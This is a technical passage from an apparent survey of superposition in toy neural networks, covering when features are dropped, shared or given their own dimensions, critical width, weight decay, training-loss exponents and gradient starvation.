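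| Sparsity | Frequency of each feature | Classed as shared after 1,500 steps | Classed as shared after 8,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 5 percent | About 8 percent | None |
| 0.99 | 1 percent | About 82 percent | None |

After 8,000 steps, every feature had a dedicated direction and the loss was close to zero. The rare features were merely late.

A network starts out with overlapping columns. If 20 columns of equal length point in random directions in 20 dimensions, each has an average overlap of 19/20 with the rest. Its dimensionality, as Elhage and colleagues define it, is then about 0.51, so it would count as shared before any training. Training removes the overlap by correcting the errors the overlap causes, which occur only when features are present.

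Bal's exact percentages need some caution because the printed formula for dimensionality omits the step that rescales each column to length 1. This changes the result for columns that have not yet reached that length. It does not affect the result at 8,000 steps, when the columns have length 1 and both formulas give the same answer.

Bal could recognize the error because the right answer was known in advance. When a model has more features than dimensions, some features are expected to share dimensions or be dropped, so it is much harder to tell that training stopped too early. Stopping too early would also distort the comparison that matters most here, since the rarest features would look shared or dropped only because they take longest to learn. One safeguard is to train for longer and see whether anything changes. If nothing does, slow learning is an unlikely explanation, but the model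 could still be on a long plateau like the one at five corners.

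## Which features end up dropped, shared or dedicated

Once a network has stopped changing, whether a feature has a direction of its own depends on how much loss the alternatives would add, and no longer on how slowly the feature is learned. Dropping a feature leaves its variance as error, while storing it in a shared direction causes interference. For two features, short formulas give the loss from each.

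### Two features in one dimension

In the toy autoencoder with two features and one dimension, each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. When a feature is present, its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I.

If the model drops the second feature, the best it can do is output the feature's average, p/2, for every input. The remaining error is the feature's variance, so dropping costs

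I (p/3 − p²/4)

If the model stores the features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias, it makes errors only when both are present, which happens with probability p². The larger value then comes out too small by the amount of the smaller one, and the smaller value comes out as zero. Both errors equal the smaller value, whose square averages 1/6, so sharing costs

(1 + I) p² / 6

Sharing is cheaper than dropping the second feature when

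p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

The limit is 0.57 for I = 1 and 0.16 for I = 0.1. If I is above 1, dropping the first feature adds less loss than dropping the second, and the same steps give a limit of 4 / (5 + 2I). The table shows what happens to the second feature in the arrangement with the lowest loss.

| Frequency of both features | Dropped if I is | Shared if I is | Dedicated if I is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
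| 0.6 | below 1 | – | above 1 |
| 0.5 | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| 0.2 | below 0.13 | 0.13 to 7.5 | above 7.5 |
| 0.1 | below 0.057 | 0.057 to 17.5 | above 17.5 |

Without the ReLU, the same arrangement would cost (1 + I)(p/3 − p²/4), which is always more than dropping the second feature.

The limits also depend on feature values. Shi and colleagues work through the same case with features that are either on or off. When both are on, they cancel completely and the model outputs zero for both, so with equal importance the loss from sharing is 2p². The loss from dropping one feature and outputting its average is p − p². The two losses are equal at p = 1/3, so the limit is 1/3 instead of 0.57.

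### The measured phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to map the two-feature case. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the frequency of both features from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The map has the same three regions as their calculation from candidate solutions, with sharp boundaries between them. By the formulas above, every importance in this range leads to sharing when the frequency is below 0.16.

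At each of these phase changes, two arrangements have the same loss, so the lowest possible loss is continuous but has a kink there. The second column of the weights, however, jumps from length 0 to length 1. Trained networks can also adjust the lengths and biases that are fixed in the formulas, so their phase boundaries may not match the calculated ones exactly.

Leaving out the bias adds another region, where two important features that are often present can end up pointing the same way, each with a weight of about 0.71. This region appears in Tom McGrath's exact solution of the bias-free model, which Shi and colleagues discuss. There, the model outputs the average of the two values for both features. If both have importance 1, sharing a direction gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, whereas dropping a feature gives p/3. With a bias, dropping a feature also gives p/3 − p²/4, so sharing no longer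 has an advantage.

Elhage and colleagues also mapped three features in two dimensions, where two features have importance 1 and the third has importance I. The same formulas give a loss of (1 + I)p²/6 for pairing the third feature with one of the others, and p²/3 for pairing the other two. When sharing is worthwhile, the third feature shares a dimension if I is below 1 and gets its own if I is above 1. At equal frequency, the most important feature is the last to lose its own dimension.

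Larger models behaved the same way. With 20 features in five dimensions, each 0.7 times as important as the one before, the less important features began sharing dimensions first as features became rarer, and sharing spread only gradually to the most important ones. With 80 features in 20 dimensions, the pattern looked like a rescaled copy.

### Equal signal strength, different outcomes

If two features i and j differ in frequency, they are both present with probability pᵢpⱼ, and storing them in opposite directions costs

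(Iᵢ + Iⱼ) pᵢ pⱼ / 6

The table applies this to four features. In each case, the partner has frequency 0.1 and importance 1.

| Feature | Frequency | Importance | Cost of dropping it | Cost of sharing with the partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| B | 0.01 | 10 | 0.0331 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00031 | 0.0017 |
| D | 0.001 | 1 | 0.00033 | 0.00003 |

The product of a feature's frequency and importance affects when it is learned, but whether it is dropped, shared or dedicated depends on the two separately. Features A and B have the same product, so their signal strength is nearly equal, and a linear autoencoder starting from small weights would begin learning them at almost the same rate. But sharing increases the loss only about half as much for B as for A. C and D also have nearly equal signal strength, a hundredth of A's, but the model does better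 to drop C, which is common and unimportant, and store D, which is rare and as important as its partner.

The reason is that a feature's own frequency affects both sides of the comparison. If D becomes ten times rarer, dropping it costs a tenth as much, but so does sharing, because D then meets its partner a tenth as often. Its importance does not cancel in this way, since part of the cost of sharing is the error on the partner. For a rare feature, sharing beats dropping when

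(1 + Iⱼ/Iᵢ) pⱼ < 2

Beside the partner in the table, any rare feature with an importance above about 0.053 is worth storing, however rare it is.

Frequency also affects which features get a dimension to themselves. Suppose the model has two dimensions for A, B and the partner. Putting A and the partner in the same dimension adds 0.0033 to the loss, while pairing B with either of them adds 0.0018. The best arrangement therefore has B share a dimension with A or the partner and gives the other its own dimension, even though B is ten times as important as either. When all features have the same product of frequency and importance, c, a pair adds c(pᵢ + pⱼ)/6 to the loss, so pairing the two rarest features adds the least.

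### Capacity as a budget

Real layers hold far more than two or three features, too many to list every arrangement. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a limited resource that the model divides among features, and they call each feature's share its capacity. Shi and colleagues show that capacity is the same quantity as the dimensionality that Elhage and colleagues use. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, the number of dimensions.

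An experiment by Elhage and colleagues with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions illustrates the budget. The table gives the capacities for the ideal shapes.

| Frequency of each feature | Arrangement | Capacities, most to least important |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Two dedicated, three dropped | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.2 | Two opposite pairs, one dropped | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 0.1 | Pentagon | 2/5 each |

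Every row adds up to 2. As features become rarer, capacity shifts from the most important features to the rest.

Scherlis and colleagues derived the best way to divide capacity among features in a simpler model with a quadratic nonlinearity and independent features that average zero. At the optimum, a small increment of capacity lowers the loss equally for every feature that has only part of a dimension, because otherwise moving capacity from one such feature to another would lower the loss further. A feature gets no capacity if even the first increment would lower the loss by less than this common amount, and it gets a full dimension if the last increment still lowers the loss by more. Very important features therefore get dedicated dimensions, unimportant ones are dropped, and those in between can share.

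Features in a middle range of importance can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Below 3, the model gives each feature either a whole dimension or none. Kurtosis is the average of a feature's fourth power divided by the square of its average square. A feature that is present with probability p and then takes a value spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a kurtosis of 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. This is close to the limit of 0.57 for two equally important features and a ReLU, but the models differ enough that the agreement may be a coincidence.

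The threshold is a property of the quadratic model, which tends to produce one large group of overlapping features, while the ReLU model forms small groups. Two features that each have a capacity of 1/2 may be easy or hard to recover, depending on how often they occur together and how the next layer uses them.

### Ten thousand features and a critical width

Guo and colleagues studied how the outcome depends on width when the number of features is large. They trained toy autoencoders on 10,000 features of equal frequency and importance, with an average of about 50 present in each input. They used Adam for 30,000 steps, and extending training to as many as 50,000 steps made no difference.

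In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with column lengths near 1 and the other with column lengths near 0. As the width increased, the second group shrank until every feature had a column of about the same length. The width at which the two groups merge is called the critical width. The network drops some features below this width and stores them all above it.

Every feature in this experiment has the same frequency and importance, so neither can determine which ones a narrow network drops. All the columns began training at length 1, so the dropped features had directions at the start and lost them. With small starting weights, a dropped feature never gets a full-length direction.

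Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions. The two-feature calculation explains why. If a network has given one feature to each dimension, it can always add another feature in the opposite direction to one of them. The benefit is proportional to the new feature's frequency, and the harm is proportional to the probability that both features are present, which is much smaller for rare, independent features. A network with only dedicated and dropped features is therefore never the best for such data.

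### Where the critical width comes from

The theory behind the critical width treats interference as random noise. When E features are present and their directions overlap about as much as random ones do, the variance of the noise on each output is proportional to E/m. The ReLU and a negative bias can filter out most of this noise on the outputs of absent features.

Features in this experiment take values between 0 and 2 when present, so dropping one costs about 0.0067. If the network stores everything, the limiting formula of Guo and colleagues gives each feature an error of about 0.88/m. The two are equal at a width of about 133. But an additional feature also adds noise to all the features that the network already stores, and including that effect doubles the width needed. With n features in total, the critical width is then approximately

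E log(n/E)

where log is the natural logarithm. For n = 10,000 and E = 50, this gives 265. The number of features present matters much more than the total. Doubling E to 100 raises the critical width to 461, while increasing the total to a million, with 50 still present at a time, raises it only to 495.

The formula assumes that E is large and n much larger, conditions that E = 50 and n = 10,000 only partly meet. The trained networks that Guo and colleagues counted as storing every feature had widths of 350 or more. When they solved the theory numerically instead of using the limiting formula, its predictions agreed well with the measured share of stored features. The formula also predicts that the critical width rises when present features vary more in strength, but in the experiments it fell.

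Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features and falls slowly as the network gets wider. Above it, the loss comes from interference and falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, so doubling the width m roughly halves the loss.

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved how much sharing can lower the loss when the ReLU is replaced with an odd power k, such as the cube, and the bias is removed. With m dimensions and equally important features of frequency p, dedicated directions can lower the loss by order p × m. Overlapping directions can lower it by order p × mᵏ, as long as there are more than mᵏ features and p is below 1/mᵏ. For a cube and ten dimensions, overlapping directions can therefore lower the loss a hundred times as much, up to constant factors, for features found in fewer than one input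 in a thousand. For more common features, the upper and lower bounds no longer match. The result describes the best possible weights, which training may not find.

### When some features are rarer than others

Guo and colleagues repeated their experiments with the frequency of the ith feature proportional to i^(−ε), so a larger ε makes the frequencies more unequal. Narrow networks tended to store the common features and drop the rare ones, and wider networks added features roughly from most to least frequent. As ε increased, the critical width rose, because the rarest features were worth storing only in wider networks. The loss fell, because the common features could use more of the space.

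A feature's own frequency hardly affected whether to store it in the two-feature calculation, but it matters in a crowded layer because the errors that occur when a feature is absent are different. In an opposite pair, the partner's leak onto the absent feature is always negative, so the ReLU removes it. In a crowded layer, many features leak onto each output, and some of the leaks are positive. A rare feature's output receives this noise just as often as a common one's, but the benefit of storing the feature is smaller the rarer it is. A more negative bias reduces this noise but also weakens the feature when it appears. This trade-off also produces the logarithm in the critical width.

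Frequency also affected how networks stored the features they kept. More common features took up more of the available dimensions and received less interference. Their columns were slightly shorter and their biases less negative. As in the six-cornered solution, longer columns went with more filtering, so a longer column is not evidence of better storage.

Features divided clearly into stored and dropped only while ε was below about 1. At ε = 2, column lengths decreased continuously from common to rare features, even in narrow networks, with no gap between the two groups. Any count of dropped features then depends on the researcher's choice of cutoff. Word frequencies in natural language correspond roughly to ε = 1, so language may be close to the point where the two groups stop being distinct.

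### Weight decay

The outcome also depends on the training method. Weight decay is a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In their work on superposition and neural scaling, Liu and colleagues used it to control how many features a toy autoencoder stores. They also tried negative values, for which they changed the rule to pull every column of the weight matrix towards length 1.

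One set of experiments used 1,000 features, with the frequency of the i-th feature proportional to 1/i, and networks of width m from 10 to 100. With strong weight decay, the network stored roughly the m most frequent features and dropped the others, much like a linear autoencoder. With weak or negative weight decay, and the same data and width, it stored nearly all of them in overlapping directions. Changing how steeply the frequencies fell did not remove this effect.

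A likely explanation is that decay shrinks every column at every step, while the training signal that keeps a column long comes only from inputs that contain the feature. The rarer the feature, the more easily decay outweighs this signal. If so, weight decay causes the network to drop some rare features that it would otherwise have shared.

Dropping features raised the error, and among networks of the same width, those with more sharing had a lower loss. When the network dropped features, its loss was close to their total frequency multiplied by 4/3, the average square of a present feature's value. When features shared dimensions, the loss was roughly inversely proportional to the network's width, m, for a wide range of frequency distributions.

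Pulling columns towards length 1 may also have affected their final lengths. Under strong sharing, Liu and colleagues found that more common features were more likely to have columns longer than 1, whereas Guo and colleagues found the opposite trend without any weight decay.

### The exponent in the loss

Squared error is a convention, and a different exponent can change which features are dropped, shared or dedicated. One output that is off by 1 adds as much squared error as 100 outputs that are each off by 0.1. If the loss uses the fourth power of the error, the large error adds 100 times as much as the 100 small ones combined. A higher exponent therefore favours spreading errors thinly over many features.

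Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained networks with a hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons on 100 features. Each feature was present in 2 percent of inputs, with a value between −1 and 1. The network had to output each feature's value if positive and zero otherwise. When trained on squared error, the network learned half of the features perfectly and did not learn the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, with a small error on each.

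One measure of the spread of errors is their standard deviation across features divided by their mean. If half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors, this ratio is exactly 1. Squared error gave a ratio of 0.999. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all gave ratios between 0.028 and 0.046, so the drop does not require an extreme exponent.

The network trained with the fourth power assigned each feature its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 combinations. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature to the neurons of another, the network's strongest output was always the second feature. The combination of neurons therefore identifies the feature. The outputs were systematically too small, which limits the leakage onto the many absent features.

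Squared error does lead to sharing in the toy autoencoder, including at frequencies as low as 2 percent. The toy autoencoder applies the ReLU to its outputs, where it can remove interference, whereas this network uses the ReLU in the hidden layer to compute the answers and has nothing to filter the outputs afterwards. The result is therefore evidence about features that a layer computes, and may not carry over to features that it only stores.

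### Features that occur together

All the formulas so far assume independent features. If two features are related, the probability that both are present replaces pᵢpⱼ in the loss from storing them in opposite directions. For two features that never occur together, this loss is zero, so they can share a dimension however common they are. If two equally important features always occur together, but with unrelated values, the loss is p/3, and dropping one of them would add less loss. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect with many features. The critical width increased when the number of features present varied more from input to input.

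Features can also share dimensions without pointing in opposite directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that overlap between related features can improve accuracy. They trained toy autoencoders on Wikipedia text, with one feature for each of 10,000 words, set to 1 if the word appeared in a passage and 0 if it did not. In these networks, "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, so a passage that contains "December" pushes up the output for "Christmas". This interference helps when "Christmas" is also present, and when it is absent, a negative bias and the ReLU can remove the false signal.

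For some words, the network relied almost entirely on interference from other words. It could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but it did much better with real passages. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages that contained the word. Such a feature is hard to classify as either shared or dropped, because its column alone barely represents it and the output depends mostly on other words.

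To distinguish the two kinds of sharing, Prieto and colleagues tested whether a linear decoder, which uses only weighted sums and a constant, could recover a word. Such a decoder cannot remove interference that requires a ReLU. In the example with two on/off features, Shi and colleagues show that no linear decoder can explain more than half of either feature's variance, while a ReLU decoder explains nearly all of it when the features are rare. Failing a linear test is therefore weak evidence that a network has dropped a feature.

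In a network of width 800, a linear decoder could explain at least half the variance of each of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that threshold only with a nonlinear decoder. Frequency therefore affects how a network shares features as well as whether it stores them. In a network of width 1,000, a linear decoder explained 98 percent of the variance of the months of the year, even though none of their directions was perpendicular to the others.

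Narrow layers and weight decay both favour the kind of sharing that uses correlations. If a layer stores every feature in its own direction and filters the interference with a ReLU, the squared lengths of its weight columns add up to about the number of stored features. If it instead projects the data onto their m strongest patterns, the total is only m, so weight decay penalizes it less. In the Wikipedia experiments, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at width 200 and weaker ones at width 800, and adding weight decay at width 800 brought the clusters back.

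Liu and colleagues found that weight decay makes networks drop rare features, but they generated their features independently, so the network had no correlations to use. When features are correlated, a network under weight decay can keep some information about a rare word through the words that usually appear with it.

The same features can change arrangement as the width increases. Prieto and colleagues generated 12 features whose correlations ran in a circle, like those between months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in the circle that principal component analysis would give. With six to ten, it stored them in opposite pairs. With 12, each had its own dimension. In the Wikipedia networks, groups of words made the change at different widths. The months became almost perpendicular at a width where the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped in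 numerical order.

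## Whether superposition removes the order

When features share dimensions, a weight change that improves one feature also affects others, so networks might not learn features in the sequence that the linear theory predicts. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen and colleagues report that their networks learned features one after another when each had its own dimension, but in parallel when the features had to share dimensions.

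### A wide network and a narrow one

The task has 1,024 features. Feature i is present with probability proportional to i^(−a), and when present, its value is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The probabilities add to 1, so an input contains one feature on average. The correct output for feature i is its value multiplied by i^(−b). The constant a sets how steeply frequency falls with i, and b sets how steeply target strength falls. With a = 1.1, the most common feature appears in about 18 percent of inputs and the rarest in about one input in 11,400.

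The wide network gives every feature its own dimension:

output = Bx

Training adjusts B, a table of 1,024 by 1,024 weights. The narrow network has only K dimensions:

output = ReLU(WᵀBWx + c)

This is the toy autoencoder with a K-by-K weight matrix, B, between compression and expansion, and with its bias written as c. The columns of W are random unit vectors. Training changes B and c but never W, so every feature, common or rare, overlaps with the others from the start. At K = 512, each feature has a dimensionality of about 1/3.

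Both networks train on squared error with SGD and new examples at every step. Time means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, as in the linear theory. The networks differ in more than width, since the wide one has no ReLU, bias or random projection.

### The moving boundary

The wide network is the one-layer network of the linear theory, which learns each feature at a rate proportional to its frequency. Adding up the remaining errors gives the loss:

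L(t) = (1/6) Σ i^(−(a+2b)) exp(−(2/3) t i^(−a))

The formula leaves out the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1, which changes only the units of time and loss. The exponential is close to 0 for features that the network has learned and close to 1 for those it has barely started on. The boundary between the two groups is where t × i^(−a) is about 1, so it moves along the list as

i_c ∝ t^(1/a)

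Nearly all the remaining loss comes from features beyond the boundary. For a long list, the sum of i^(−(a+2b)) from i_c onwards is proportional to i_c^(−(a+2b−1)), provided that a + 2b is above 1. Substituting the position of the boundary gives

L ∝ t^(−(a+2b−1)/a)

With a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so training ten times as long reduces the loss by only 19 percent. The trained networks followed the predicted curves closely. In one snapshot at time 1,000, the wide network had learned about 400 of the 1,024 features, and the weights for the rest were still at their starting values. For a = 1.1, the formula gives a boundary between learned and unlearned features near feature 370 at that time.

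In the narrow network, the measured exponent was about 1 at widths of 128, 256 and 512, whatever the values of a and b. With that exponent, training ten times as long reduces the loss to a tenth. Chen and colleagues describe the change from 0.09 to 1 as a more than tenfold acceleration.

### How slow the sequential case is

The ratio of exponents exaggerates the difference, because 0.09 is the exponent for an infinite list of features. With a = 1.1, about half of the total in an infinite list would come from features after the 1,024th, which the wide network does not have to learn. The table shows the results of the loss formula for both cases, with b = 0.

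| Time | Boundary | Loss left, endless list | Loss left, 1,024 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Feature 6 | 76% | 54% |
| 100 | Feature 46 | 62% | 27% |
| 1,000 | Feature 369 | 50% | 7% |
| 10,000 | Past feature 1,024 | 41% | 0.08% |

Between times 1,000 and 10,000, the loss for 1,024 features falls by a factor of more than 90, much faster than 1/t. The measured exponents probably still matched 0.09 because the fitted formula includes a constant. Until the boundary nears the end of the list, leaving out the rarest features lowers the loss by a nearly constant amount, which that term can account for.

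Comparing the losses directly gives better evidence for an acceleration. For part of training, a narrow network of width 512 had a clearly lower loss than the theory predicts for the wide one.

The advantage also depends on how steeply target strength declines. At b = 0.5, the steepest decline that Chen and colleagues tested, the sequential exponent is exactly 1 for every value of a. The formula predicts that with a steeper decline, the wide network's loss would fall faster than 1/t and sharing would no longer improve the exponent.

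### Mixed signals

The proposed explanation is that random compression mixes the features. Each of the K dimensions combines common and rare features, and no feature is weighted more heavily than another because all columns of W have the same length. Every weight in B therefore receives gradients from common features, so none is updated only when a rare feature appears.

Chen and colleagues plotted the loss on each feature over time. In the wide network, the loss dropped first on common features and then on progressively rarer ones. In the narrow network, the losses stayed close together as they fell. The trained weights lay along the diagonal of B in the wide network but were spread across all of B in the narrow one.

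Their appendix analyses an extreme form of mixing, in which several features share the same direction in a network without a ReLU or bias. Take two features with target strength 1 whose squares average 0.1 and 0.001. With separate weights, the network learns them at rates of 0.1 and 0.001. If they share one direction, a single weight s controls both, each output is s(x₁ + x₂), and s approaches its final value at a rate of 2 × (0.1 + 0.001) = 0.202. The output for the rare feature then responds about 200 times as fast as it would with its own weight.

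The network cannot distinguish the two features, so s settles at 1/2. The error on the common feature falls from 0.1 to about 0.025, while the error on the rare one rises from 0.001 to about 0.025. The total error roughly halves and the two errors become equal, but the rare feature's output is much worse than if the network had ignored it. Equal losses are therefore not evidence that a network has learned its features equally well.

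The same problem affects the comparison of learning times. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, the narrow network's loss in mid-training is on the order of 0.01, or about 0.00001 per feature if spread evenly over all 1,024. The most common feature began at about 0.03, so it has lost more than 99.9 percent of its starting error. The rarest began at about 0.000015 and has lost only a third, so it may not have reached the halfway point that defines its learning time, which the most common feature passed long before. Chen and colleagues plot losses rather than learning times, so their plots don't show whether superposition removes the order or mainly evens out the errors.

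### Where the exponent comes from

A second calculation in the appendix treats the random directions as if they averaged out perfectly. Every weight in B then approaches its final value at the same rate, which is (N/K)² times the average variance of the features, where N is the number of features. For K = 512 and a = 1.1, this rate is about 45 times lower than the wide network's rate for the most common feature and about 45 times higher than its rate for the rarest.

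This would explain why the data's frequencies stop mattering, but not why the loss falls as 1/t. If everything improved at the same rate, the loss would fall exponentially towards its final value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neither calculation gives the exponent of 1, which appears only with the ReLU and bias, and they leave its origin as an open problem.

The averaging also describes these data poorly, because the most common feature alone gives one direction in the compressed space roughly 90 times the average variance. In *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) analysed a linear model that receives its inputs through a fixed random projection and predicts a single number. They proved that the part of the error that depends on training time falls as t^(−(a−1)/a), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the sequential exponent for b = 0. Their simulations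 gave fitted exponents of 0.34 for a = 1.5 and 0.49 for a = 2, close to the predicted 0.33 and 0.5.

*Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (Chen, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) gives a more general result that covers targets of declining strength. In the same symbols, its exponent is (a + 2b − 1)/a, which is again the sequential value. Random projection preserves the power law in the data's variances, so a linear model still learns the high-variance directions first.

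Random mixing alone therefore does not remove the dependence on the data. The models in these two studies predict one output instead of 1,024, so the results do not contradict the measured exponent. They do make it more likely that the ReLU and bias are essential to that exponent.

An exponent of 1 can also arise when learning is strictly sequential. Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation for the wide network with frequencies proportional to e^(−0.5i), which fall much faster than a power law. At time t, the boundary feature has a frequency proportional to 1/t, and the frequencies of all the features beyond it add up to a fixed multiple of that, so the remaining loss is also proportional to 1/t. The fitted exponent was 0.98. Only the losses on individual features can distinguish this case from parallel learning.

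### Letting the directions change

Because its columns are fixed, the narrow network cannot store some features and leave out others. It can strengthen or weaken a dimension through B, but every dimension mixes many features. A network that learns its own directions can drop rare features, as Guo and colleagues found, or give common ones more space.

Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with trainable compression and expansion, for a = 1.1 and b = 0. This gives the network five times as many trainable weights at width 512.

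| Width K | Exponent with trained directions |
| --- | --- |
| 128 | 1.08 |
| 256 | 0.99 |
| 512 | 0.99 |

Training the directions gave about the same exponents as keeping them fixed, and it lowered the loss by about 0.001 when the loss was around 0.01. Chen and colleagues conclude that random directions are nearly optimal in mid-training, though they expect trained ones to reach a lower loss eventually.

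The fast decline in loss therefore does not depend on freezing the directions, at least for this one choice of a and b. It is less clear whether the network still learns features in parallel, because the comparison covers only the total loss. A network could keep an exponent near 1 even if it stored common features before rare ones or dropped some of the rare ones.

### A temporary lead

The narrow network has a lower loss than the wide one only in the middle of training. It spreads its error over many features, while the wide network has almost no error on the features it has learned and nearly the full error on the rest. For a time, the narrow network's many small errors add up to less than the wide network's total error. Then interference makes the narrow network's loss level off above zero, while the wide network's loss continues towards zero and falls below it.

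Among narrow networks with a = 1.1 and b = 0, the final loss was proportional to K^(−1.30) for widths K from 32 to 512, so halving the width multiplied the loss by about 2.5. Wider networks also took more compute to train, which Chen and colleagues estimated as training time multiplied by K². They found that the width with the lowest loss for a given amount of compute roughly doubled when compute grew tenfold. A narrow layer is therefore a good choice only for short training.

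### The exponent in language models

Chen and colleagues suggest that their finding may apply to large language models. Shi and colleagues are more cautious in their survey, and treat the result as holding within its own model and assumptions.

The exponent measured in language models is different. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fitted the training curves of the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The part of the loss that training can remove fell roughly as t^(−1/3), with time again adjusted for the learning rate. When they let the exponent vary, the fits for four of the models gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. Training ten times as long therefore cuts this part of the loss by a factor of about 2, compared with 10 in the narrow toy network. Liu and Gore are two of the four researchers behind the superposition result, and they cite it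 here only as preliminary evidence that other sets of exponents may exist.

After Liu and Gore subtracted each model's final loss, the loss curves for different model sizes coincided, so the narrower models were not ahead in mid-training. This is only a partial test because all of these models probably rely on superposition, which leaves none without it for comparison.

The smaller exponent may come from the way language models produce their outputs. They assign a score to every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the explanation starts from the fact that a confident prediction requires large differences between scores. If β is the typical size of these differences, the loss is proportional to 1/β over much of training, and the slope that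 drives β upwards is proportional to 1/β². It follows that

dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^(−1/3)

The derivation does not involve feature frequencies, and the exponent stayed near 1/3 in experiments on data with a power-law structure. Chen and colleagues' toy networks use squared error and no softmax, so their exponent would not be expected to carry over even if their account of mixing were correct.

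A total loss that falls as t^(−1/3) is consistent with many orders of learning. The losses on individual tokens are better evidence of the order. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that these drop at widely different times, so superposition has not made language models learn everything in parallel.

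## Whether learning a feature late decides its fate

Networks often store late-learned features poorly, either because learning a feature late harms how it is stored or because a weak training signal causes both the delay and the poor storage.

### Three ways to lose a feature

A network with limited capacity can leave out a feature even when the omission causes errors, because storing the feature would add more error through interference than it would remove. Bal trained a toy autoencoder on 32 features in eight dimensions, with each feature 0.9 times as important as the one before and present in 5 percent of inputs. The model dropped the ten least important features and stored the other 22.

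A network can also fail to learn a feature when other features predict the same output. Once the network gets the answer right using one of them, there may be too little error left for it to learn much from the rest.

Finally, training can stop too soon, as it did in Bal's short runs, where rare features only looked shared.

| Reason for the loss | State at the end of training | Change that should rescue the feature |
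| --- | --- | --- |
| No room | Errors remain, but storing the feature would raise the loss | Widen the layer |
| Error already removed | Inputs with the feature cause little error | Break the link between the competing feature and the correct output |
| Training stopped | Errors remain and the loss is still falling | Train for longer |

Rescuing a lost feature identifies why it was lost, but doesn't show that learning it late contributed to the loss. Showing that requires changing the order in which features are learned while holding the width, the data and the features fixed. In Bal's model, low importance alone could explain the dropped features. Starting early doesn't guarantee that a feature survives either. In the narrow networks of Guo and colleagues, every feature began training with a full-length column, and many lost theirs.

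### Gradient starvation

Classification provides the clearest account of how one feature can remove another's training signal. A classifier turns its output into a probability for each class. Under the usual loss, cross-entropy, the slope of the loss on each example is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class. Once the model is confident and correct, the example has almost no further effect on the weights.

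Suppose feature 1 is present in every example and feature 2 in one example out of ten. When present, each equals +1 for one class and −1 for the other, so both always indicate the right answer. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. The second weight grows at the rate

dw₂/dt = 0.1 / (1 + e^(w₁ + w₂))

At the start, the model assigns the wrong class a probability of 0.5. By the time w₁ reaches 4.6, that probability is below 0.01 and w₂ is growing at less than a fiftieth of its original speed.

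Without feature 1 in the data, w₂ would reach 2 at time 84, and the model would be 88 percent confident on an example containing only feature 2. With feature 1, w₂ is 0.37 at time 84, the model is 59 percent confident on the same example, and w₂ doesn't reach 2 until nearly time 10²⁶. Feature 2 has the same frequency, importance and target strength in both cases.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) analysed data of this kind and named the effect gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated it with points in a plane, using a ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points let a straight line separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training,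 weight decay and a switch to Adam made no difference.

Their formal definition compares trained networks: feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the network's final response to feature 2. They proved that this happens for two interacting features of unequal strength, in a network whose internal features hardly change during training. The theorem describes the network at the end of training, so it does not establish that learning order causes the weaker response. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that the proof does not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training.

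Pezeshki and colleagues also tested a remedy that penalizes large outputs instead of large weights, which limits how confident the model can become. They trained networks to classify coloured images of handwritten digits as low or high. The colour matched the label in 80 to 90 percent of training images, but in only 10 percent of test images. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 percent, close to the 73.0 percent of a network trained on grey images. The network still learned the colour, but it also used the shape of the digit. They tuned the penalty with access to the test data, so 68.4 percent is optimistic.

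### Ignored features are often still there

A network can learn a feature but make little use of it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined networks that relied on shortcuts, such as the background of a photograph. These networks had often also learned the relevant feature, but their final layer gave the shortcut too much weight. Retraining only that layer, on a small set of images where the background did not predict the label, matched or beat the best existing methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts.

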